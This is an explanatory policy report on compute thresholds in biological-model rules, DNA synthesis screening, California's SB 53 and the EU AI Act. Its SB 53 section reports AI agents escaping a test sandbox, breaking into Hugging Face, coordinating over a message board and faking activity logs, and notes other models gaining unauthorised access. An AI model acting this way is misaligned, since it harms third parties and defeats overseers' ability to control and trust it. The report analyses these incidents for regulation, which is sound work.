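The 2023 US executive order applied reporting duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). The lower threshold was an interim figure, which the Secretary of Commerce was to replace and then keep up to date.

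The clause gives no reason for the number, but the concern behind it is clear enough. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, explains that people could misuse biological design tools to create new pathogens or toxins, or to evade safety checks on DNA orders. Because these tools need much less compute than general models, a single compute threshold for both would either miss the biological tools or cover many harmless chatbots.

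ESM3's training compute was about ten times the biological threshold. The largest Evo 2 model used more than twenty times the threshold, but it appeared after President Trump had revoked the order. The smaller Evo 2 is so close to the threshold that rounding its parameter count could change which side it falls on, and Evo 1 is far below. The word "primarily" left another gap, because a language model trained on a trillion tokens of DNA among 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text would not have been subject to the biological threshold.

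Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a biological threshold made sense at all. They wanted evidence that capability in this field rises predictably with compute, but such evidence was scarce in 2024. They also worried that a low threshold would cover too many developers. A training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $194,000 in chip rental, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford.

The compute threshold for biological models lapsed with the 2023 order. The main federal policies that followed cover research and materials instead. A White House policy on high-risk life-science research holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting risks, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Another policy, on DNA purchases, grew out of a different part of that order.

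### Does danger rise with compute?

General skill does seem to rise with compute. ESM3's developers compared versions with 1.4 to 98 billion parameters and found that larger ones solved harder design problems and gained more from later tuning. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* describes a newer family of protein models, with up to 6 billion parameters, whose representations of proteins improved steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

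A model can be skilled with proteins in general without being dangerous, however, and Evo 2 is the best evidence of this. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. When they tried to generate human viral proteins with it, the results were effectively random. Evo 2 used more training compute than any other biological model in the table, yet it had almost no ability in the area that worries regulators most. A much smaller model trained on those genomes could well be more dangerous.

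Extra computation after training also helps. In a harmless test, Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to write Morse code messages into the predicted structure of mouse DNA. Evo 2 proposed many candidate pieces of DNA, and the researchers scored them with other models and kept the best. The designs improved steadily as the number of candidates grew. A count of training compute excludes this extra computation, as it excludes longer reasoning in language models.

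A threshold of 10^23 FLOP could therefore still have identified large, broadly skilled biological models, but it would have been a poor way to find the most dangerous ones. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, points out that developers can build many biological tools with modest compute and openly available data, so the control points that work for large language models may not apply.

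### How much risk the models add

The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, conducted the broadest recent survey of biological AI tools. They found 1,131 tools, developed in 76 countries, and assessed 57 of the most advanced for capabilities relevant to misuse, maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 were rated red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. Zakaria adds that over 60 percent of the red group are open source, so nobody can recall them.

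These ratings describe what a tool might contribute to misuse, not how likely anyone is to succeed with it, and RAND itself calls existing assessments mostly static and descriptive. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) was more sceptical. It reviewed the research on language models and biological tools, found much of it speculative or methodologically weak, and concluded that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk. Its criticism of the evidence remains relevant, but its conclusion is two years old. Researchers have since used generative models to design complete genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, and some of those viruses worked in the laboratory. The experiment doesn't show that an amateur could produce such a virus, or that the same methods would work for viruses that infect people.

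Turning a design into a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and specialised models give little help with any of these. They return a sequence or a score, which is mostly useful to people who already know what to do with it. A general assistant could help a beginner more, because it can explain the result, plan the next step and suggest what went wrong.

So far the evidence that AI assistants help beginners in a real laboratory is weak. An early RAND study found that the language models then available did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran an experiment with novices doing laboratory work. A later analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. This makes the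 result less reassuring, because newer models may make fewer mistakes, although the need for practical skill will remain an obstacle. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also argues that in most earlier tests a model answered one question at a time, which probably understates the help it can give over a long exchange.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that AI agents can already carry out initial steps in choosing and operating several specialised biological tools, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. A general-purpose assistant trained with more than 10^25 FLOP might run a biological tool trained with 10^22, and neither figure measures what the two can do together. A general compute threshold still has some value because it gives a regulator a reason to test the assistant with such tools attached, but it doesn't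 cover capable assistants that fall below it, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

Testing biological models for dangerous abilities, instead of counting compute, requires deciding which abilities to test for. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), developers and policymakers have not agreed on which capabilities of these models create the greatest risks.

### Screening orders for DNA

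Laboratories usually buy long pieces of synthetic DNA from specialised suppliers. Refusing a dangerous order blocks it whether the design came from a large model, a small one or no model at all. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes the usual procedure from inside a company that makes DNA. The supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

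The industry's common standard is voluntary. Gammack notes that screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from one that doesn't. The US government first used research funding to change this. Under the 2023 order, the White House science office (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which set out how suppliers should screen. Recipients of federal life-science funding had to buy only from suppliers that followed it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025 a new executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

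The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a considerably stricter system:

- Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
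- Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- NIST will test screeners and suppliers itself instead of relying on their own assurances.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier. A Senate bill from January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene synthesis companies, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

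The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also support mandatory screening. They signed FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which warned of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode, in a passage that Senator Ossoff's office (2026) quoted to the White House. AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that another industry operates, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed.

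It is harder to establish how well screening works. Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed sequences could get past suppliers' screening tools, which led to updated detection methods. The weakness is inherent in comparing sequences with known threats, which becomes less reliable as designs grow less like anything in nature. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) says the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry reaches both goals, some suppliers will miss dangerous orders. NIST's tests should eventually provide better evidence than suppliers' own accounts, though its work depends on funding.

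A national rule also leaves buyers free to order from foreign suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins expects that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market, even without a treaty.

### Withholding dangerous data

Evo 2's developers had to decide what to leave out before training, because they planned to publish the model, its code and its data. Besides trying to draw out viral proteins, they tested the exclusion in two ways. The model predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly, and its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses function. This is good evidence that the exclusion worked in the published model.

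Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task could undo the protection gained by leaving data out of a model's training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) notes that in language models, leaving data out has proved more robust than adding safeguards after training, but that researchers had hardly studied how further training affects the risks of biological models. ESM3's developers instead published a version with 1.4 billion parameters and offered access to larger ones through an online service, where the operator can still restrict use.

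Excluding data on human viruses from training also hinders medical research. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict which variants might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. A model trained without such data is of little use for these tasks.

Tiered access is meant to preserve such uses by giving only vetted scientists the datasets most relevant to misuse. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND proposal along these lines. Pharmaceutical companies already keep much of their data private, so open data from universities and research institutes is the greater concern, and restricting it could slow research. There is little direct evidence on how well tiered access would work. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from published papers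 and open software. No one can recall data that others have already downloaded, so the approach is most useful for future datasets.

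## California's threshold and the 2026 models that fell below it

In 2026, some of the general-purpose models that the main compute thresholds were meant for turned out to fall below one, as biological models do. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. Critics had already found a different gap in the law that summer, when OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems and state officials said OpenAI had no duty to report it.

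### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out its definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

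The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). A model that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. If the law counted only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler recommended, the same model would be below the threshold.

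The duties depend on the size of the developer:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours.
- A large frontier developer must also publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and review it every year. It faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

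Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to the office's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

A developer with $10 billion in revenue but no training run above 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier developer, so none of the law's duties apply to it.

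According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53's sponsors narrowed the bill to answer opponents' concerns. They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's proposed power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions every year, starting in 2027, and the Legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them.

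At the time this seemed a small sacrifice, because few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and the developers of the best ones seemed likely to pass it soon. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praised the limited scope but warned that a fixed threshold would drift away from the capability it was supposed to represent. It assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability takes almost four and a half years to fall tenfold, which would give the yearly reviews plenty of time. If it falls tenfold every year instead, then by the first review the threshold will already be more than ten times too high for the abilities that legislators had in mind in September 2025.

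### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined the models to a computing environment without general internet access. The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, having inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

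Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated and published their findings in late August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on their own) found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

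Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These incidents did not trigger SB 53 either.

### Why OpenAI had no duty to report it

At a state Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Readers could easily take "threshold" to mean training compute. A remark by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, was also ambiguous. She called it "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the level of threat that requires an incident report, but the remark also fits the compute threshold, which few models exceeded in 2025.

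The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains Snow's answer better. In the text that the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) gives, and in the summary by the National Law Review, an incident must belong to one of four categories:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.
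3. Loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to draw it out does not count.

Nobody died or was physically injured when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves only the deception category, which lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI examined soon after the breach. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that the incident might meet some parts of the definition, but that it was far from clear that it met all of them.

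Arnold and Llerena dispute KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. They point out that the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to produce the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill in a controlled setting, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed it to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Their reading follows the wording of the law more closely than KQED's does.

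They were less sure about deception itself, because in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The report by METR and Redwood Research, published about two weeks after Snow testified, describes faked logs and makes deception much easier to argue. The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is still the hardest to satisfy. An official could reason that a breach with limited financial harm falls far short of 50 deaths. Someone who sees the breach as a warning could answer that models which escape, coordinate and falsify records have shown the sort of behaviour that might cause a catastrophe once models are more capable. The law gives no test for deciding between these views, so OpenAI could plausibly conclude that it had no duty to report.

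Arnold and Llerena call the models frontier models and attribute the gap entirely to the definition of an incident, not to how much compute OpenAI used. A lower compute threshold would therefore not have changed OpenAI's position. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically, so their laws have the same gap.

The compute threshold could still exclude a similar breach in future. Each of the model-specific categories refers to a "frontier model", and a catastrophic risk under the law must also involve one. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP escaped from a test and broke into another company, its developer would not have to report it, even under a much broader definition of an incident. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5.6 Sol or of the unreleased model, so outsiders can't tell whether the breach involved a model above the threshold.

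The public might have learned less from a mandatory report than from what OpenAI eventually disclosed. The report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, and the California Legislature exempted such reports from the state's public records law. According to Arnold and Llerena, existing state laws also require these reports to include little more than a date and a short summary. They want a low threshold for requiring such simple reports, and investigative powers for officials who need to know more.

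### What the state has proposed since

Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to recommend changes to the law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that his requests included a wider definition of reportable incidents, to cover a range of cases in which developers lose control of their models. OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, asked the state for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

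GovAI, the research centre where Heim and Koessler wrote their paper on compute thresholds, made more detailed suggestions the same month. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends requiring developers to report near misses as well as actual harm, including incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases and rules on which records developers must keep. The limits OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood Research are a good argument for both.

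California's agencies responded on 18 November with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the 85-page report calls for disclosure of incidents like the Hugging Face breach. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, summarises the proposal as a duty to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The report also recommends licensed independent auditors, a power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on using AI to develop AI.

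The proposed duty to report loss of control would address the part of SB 53 that most clearly excluded the breach. But the compute threshold does not appear in the main recommendations listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), or in CalMatters' longer list.

Whether the new rules would apply below 10^26 FLOP depends on how the Legislature defines the companies they cover. The California Governor's announcement promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", which taken literally would include a university laboratory, while Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier AI company. If the Legislature keeps SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, the standards would apply only to companies with at least one training run above 10^26 FLOP. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into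 practice, Ziosi (2026) also treats California's choice of which companies to cover as unsettled.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Two weeks later, Anthropic gave California a reason to review the compute threshold itself. The company made the disclosure during a debate about a different limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that developers agree on a limit for pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text, to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without supervision. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with data on several generations of Claude.

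IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) both report his statement that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and that many had used considerably less. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added on social media that the models below 10^26 include some that "pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) and a reply to that post on the forum LessWrong relay McCandlish's comments.

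McCandlish's count covers the same main training stages as SB 53, including reinforcement learning, so most of these models probably fall below California's legal threshold as well as below the round number. If Anthropic had counted only pretraining, adding reinforcement learning might have put its models over the threshold.

"Probably" is necessary because Anthropic withheld both the total for each model and the method of counting. Nobody outside the company can tell whether "considerably less" means 7 × 10^25 or 7 × 10^24. McCandlish also didn't explain whether the totals include compute used to generate training data with other models or to train a teacher model. If Anthropic distilled some of its smaller Claude models from a much larger one, counting the larger model's training compute could put the smaller ones above 10^26.

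Kaplan's main argument was about loss, but it also helps to explain how a model can reach the frontier without a record-breaking amount of compute. He compared pretraining loss with a capability score that Anthropic bases on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. These are the figures for OpenAI's models, as IT之家 gives them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
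| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher, a difference Kaplan attributed to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of all but scored 12 points below o3. A limit on pretraining loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

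A limit on total training compute avoids part of this problem because it includes reinforcement learning. But Kaplan's figures are consistent with Epoch AI's objection that a single total counts every operation equally, regardless of how much capability it adds.

Kaplan also warned that restricting pretraining alone could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing the task properly. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, its larger recent models did better than its smaller ones. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan acknowledged that larger models are also more likely to notice that they are being tested, so the real difference may be smaller. SB 53 counts compute from both stages equally, so it gives developers no reason to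 shift compute from one to the other.

### How much compute the leading models use

Anthropic's statement and David Sacks's estimate four days earlier that the leading models were trained with about 10^27 FLOP could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. Anthropic was describing "most" of a year's Claude models, which include small ones, and a few large models could have used ten times as much compute as the rest. Sacks may also have been referring to other companies' models.

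Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who replied to backslashN, thought McCandlish's words were consistent with Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 too. He placed Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below that threshold, and possibly Opus 5. This is one informed outsider's inference from a carefully worded sentence, but it fits the facts better than the idea that everything Anthropic released was below the threshold.

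Past growth offers another check. Training compute for the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year. If that had continued from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, the largest models of mid-2026 would have taken

2 × 10^25 × 5^3.25 ≈ 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Model or group | Training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10^24 (pretraining only) | Calculated from DeepSeek's figures |
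| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | Anthropic's statement |
| Mythos and Fable | above 10^26 | Nesov's inference |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 2 × 10^26 | Reports cited by Ord, with equal pretraining and post-training |
| Leading models | about 10^27 | Sacks |
| Largest models of mid-2026 | 3.7 × 10^27 | Extrapolation at fivefold growth |

Anthropic's statement deserves the most weight for its own models, since the company has the records and would take a serious risk by misstating them. But Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25, so it benefits from evidence that 10^26 is too high. Sacks was arguing against a threshold of 10^25, so a high figure for the leading models helped his argument too. He did not say which models he meant. If he is right, training compute for the largest models has grown a little under threefold a year since GPT-4, well below the earlier trend.

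The table's estimates for competing models differ by a factor of more than 100, which is a problem for legislators. Developers have published almost none of the true totals. SB 53 does not fix this because its duties begin only above 10^26 FLOP, so a developer that stays below that threshold does not have to show anyone its calculation.

### Below the threshold, but still expensive

Whatever the exact totals, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses models that were at the frontier in 2026. For such a model, SB 53 doesn't require a public report, a report if the model deceives its developer, or a summary of the risks from using it internally. Anthropic published safety reports on its recent models, but another company could legally publish nothing. If Mythos or another Claude model did exceed 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic is still a frontier developer and must publish its framework, which reduces the loss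 of oversight. A rival that kept every training run below the threshold would escape the law, even if its models were as capable as Anthropic's.

Newsom had made a related objection in 2024, when he vetoed the stricter bill, SB 1047. He warned in his veto message, quoted by KQED, that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He later signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with a great deal of compute.

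backslashN drew a more sweeping conclusion from Anthropic's disclosure, calling it really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The fear is that if frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, groups whose chips nobody monitors may soon be able to train one.

The costs suggest that this point is further off. A run just below 10^26 FLOP costs almost $194 million in chip rental. If "considerably less" means a tenth of that, a run of 10^25 FLOP still costs $19 million, uses 16,384 chips for 18 days, and takes a million times the compute used to fine-tune s1. A cluster of that size is hard to hide from a supplier or government that keeps track of chips.

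The $19 million covers only the final training run, and only for a developer that already knows how to get frontier performance from it. Anthropic found its methods through years of research and many other training runs, increasingly using its own models. A start-up could raise $19 million, but it would not have Anthropic's training tasks, data or experience. The disclosure is good evidence that the legal threshold is too high, but it only very weakly suggests that a small group can now build a frontier model.

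Secrecy protects this advantage only temporarily, and the methods may spread faster than the law changes. California's Legislature returns on 7 December. According to Wiblin, a law it passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028 unless two-thirds of both houses vote to make it urgent or the governor calls a special session. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling tenfold a year, abilities that take 10^26 FLOP today would by then take less than 10^25, so a threshold lowered to 10^25 through the ordinary process would already be too high to cover them.

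## The EU AI Act: a threshold that regulators can look behind

The EU AI Act starts from a training compute threshold, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can exempt a model above the threshold, add one below it, or move the threshold. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had done any of these. In California, the Legislature has to pass a new law to change the state's compute threshold, and state officials can't extend the law to a capable model that falls below it.

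### What happens at 10^23 and 10^25

The Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks competently. That definition contains no numerical threshold, so the European Commission supplied one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a billion-parameter model on a lot of data typically takes about that much compute.

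The figure is only an indication. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, while a smaller model that handles many different tasks well is general-purpose. In another of the Commission's examples, a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose because it produces neither language nor images. By the same reasoning, the DNA model Evo 2 would not count as general-purpose.

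The provider of a general-purpose model is usually the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name. It must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. If the provider releases the model for free under an open-source licence and publishes its parameters, only the copyright policy and the training data summary are required.

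Above 10^25 FLOP, European Commission's *Article 51* sets out a presumption that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The model then counts as one with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for instance through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. An open-source licence no longer exempts its provider from anything, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the further duties:

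- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Since developers plan their chip use in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main pretraining run begins. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

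The Act's duty to report incidents is also broader than California's. The AI Office reads it as covering serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, even if nobody is injured. These include cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control. The Act might therefore have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach if GPT-5.6 Sol took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

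The training compute that providers estimate includes generating private synthetic data but not training a teacher model. Their estimates may be off by up to 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used slightly more than 10^25.

### Exemption, designation and a new threshold

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model poses no systemic risk. The provider would usually use actual or predicted benchmark results and design details to show that the model falls short of the most advanced models. The burden of proof is on the provider. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The duties continue to apply until the Commission accepts the argument, and the provider must notify the Commission again if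 the facts change substantially.

GPT-4 shows why the Act needs this procedure. It exceeds the threshold, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which falls below it, scores about three times as high on the Artificial Analysis index. Anyone who put GPT-4 on the market today would have a strong case for an exemption, while regulators would need to bring DeepSeek's model under the rules for models above the threshold.

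That correction is designation. The Commission can give a model systemic-risk status on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters;
- the size or quality of the training data;
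- the training compute, or an indication of it such as cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text and images;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's adaptability, autonomy and access to tools;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access;
- the number of registered end users.

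Recital 111 of the Act calls for an overall assessment of whether a model poses systemic risk, so no single criterion settles the decision. For models that run AI agents, the European Commission says that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision. The provider can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and only for reasons that have arisen since.

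The Commission can also change the threshold for everyone through a delegated act, which is secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Under Article 51, the Commission must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and it may add benchmarks to the test. JRC (2025), an overview from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, introduces outside studies on how the Commission might use other evidence.

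One of these studies, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining several benchmarks into a weighted score and comparing it with that of a reference model chosen by the regulator. It suggests using benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, the programming test HumanEval and a set of difficult mathematics problems, and reviewing the method every six months. Frequent reviews are essential because regulators can't use a test to identify frontier models if every good model gets a near-perfect score, and DeepSeek-R1 already came close to a perfect score on MATH-500.

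Another study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, examines how widely people use a model. Some harms, such as those from biased answers, become systemic only through wide use, so a popular model could qualify as a systemic risk even if its abilities are fairly ordinary.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Many companies build on a model that somebody else trained. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the result if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other.

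For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. If the original had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the new provider takes on all the duties, including notification.

The low-compute post-training of recent years rarely uses close to a third of the original model's training compute. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 5 percent as many chip-hours as training V3, and fine-tuning s1 took a far smaller share of its base model's compute. An outside company that repeated either project would not normally become a provider, even though each greatly improved the original model's reasoning. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

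The rule can also leave a model with no one required to notify. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. Suppose another company adds 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.07 × 10^25, since the guidelines count the compute behind any parameters a developer reuses. But the modification uses only about a tenth of the original compute, so the company would not normally be the provider, and DeepSeek's own version has not changed. The Commission could still decide otherwise, because the one-third rule is only indicative and the test is whether the model's capabilities or risks have changed significantly.

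### How the Commission has used its powers

The duties for providers have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The Commission could decide on exemptions and designations from 2 August 2025, but could not investigate or fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026.

| Power | What is publicly known by early December 2026 |
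|---|---|
| Notifications above 10^25 FLOP | No public list or count |
| Exemptions sought or granted | None |
| Designations below 10^25 FLOP | None |
| Changes to the threshold | Governments and experts have urged one; no change |
| Formal requests for information | First sent on 24 August 2026 |
| Fines on model providers | None |

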